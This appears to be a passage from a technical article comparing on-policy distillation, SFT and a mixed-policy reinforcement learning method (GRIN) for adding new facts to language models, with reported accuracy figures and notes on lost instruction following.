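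On-policy training alone evidently doesn't protect instruction following. All the training prompts were questions about a single paper, so nothing in the data preserved the model's responses to other requests. Distillation restores a behaviour when the prompts call for it and the teacher still has it.

Other studies found that on-policy distillation is better at inserting facts than Cho and colleagues' results suggest. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reported 89% accuracy with it on questions about new facts under strict scoring, compared with 80% for SFT, while continual pre-training did poorly. *RoCo-ACE* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared on-policy distillation with SFT on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images. SFT on news and facts about people and places raised accuracy from 16.4% to 20.1%, but lowered the average on six tests of general visual ability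 and safety from 57.2 to 31.8. Distillation raised accuracy to 20.9% and lowered the general average only to 55.1.

The source of the SFT answers may explain part of the disagreement over forgetting. Hong and colleagues trained on the dataset's reference answers, while Cho and colleagues used answers the original model generated with the document in its prompt. SFT on a model's own wording may cause much less forgetting, though that wouldn't explain why distillation damaged Llama so much.

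### Mixed-policy reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning is even worse at adding facts. If the model has never learned when to discard velmorin, all the answers in a GRPO group may be wrong and earn the same reward, so training has no correct answer to reinforce.

*From Memorization to Absorption* (August 2026) adds a correct answer to each group, which makes the training "mixed-policy". Its method, GRIN, first runs SFT on simple questions that the model extracts from the documents. The model then writes more varied questions, with answers based on the text, and reinforcement learning uses both.

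Suppose the model writes eight wrong answers that each earn a reward of 0, and the supplied answer earns 2. The average reward of the nine answers is 0.22, so the supplied answer is 1.78 above it, and the update pulls the model strongly towards that answer. If six of the model's eight answers later earn 2, the average rises to 1.56 and the supplied answer is only 0.44 above it, so the model then learns mostly from its own attempts.

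The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on pages about subjects it didn't know, then tested it without the pages. The table shows percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Single facts | Several facts at once | Inference from facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the varied questions | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| GRPO without supplied answers | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Supervised training plus DPO | 43.4 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
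| Self-Tuning, the best earlier method | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 |
| No training, page in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 |

Models trained with GRIN recalled single facts about as well as those trained with Self-Tuning, but were much better at combining them. Extra training didn't close the gap. On a second set of documents, which contradicted what the model had already learned, the supervised methods levelled off well below GRIN, even after 50 passes.

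GRIN's main results measure only how well the model learned the documents, so they don't show what happened to its instruction following. The method includes an unusually strong penalty for departing from a reference model, which might limit any loss of instruction following. But it also rewards the model for putting its answer between special tags, which the model could keep doing when a prompt asks for a different format. A hospital using GRIN would need to run IFEval and the refusal tests afterwards, and might have to distil from the original chat model as a separate step.
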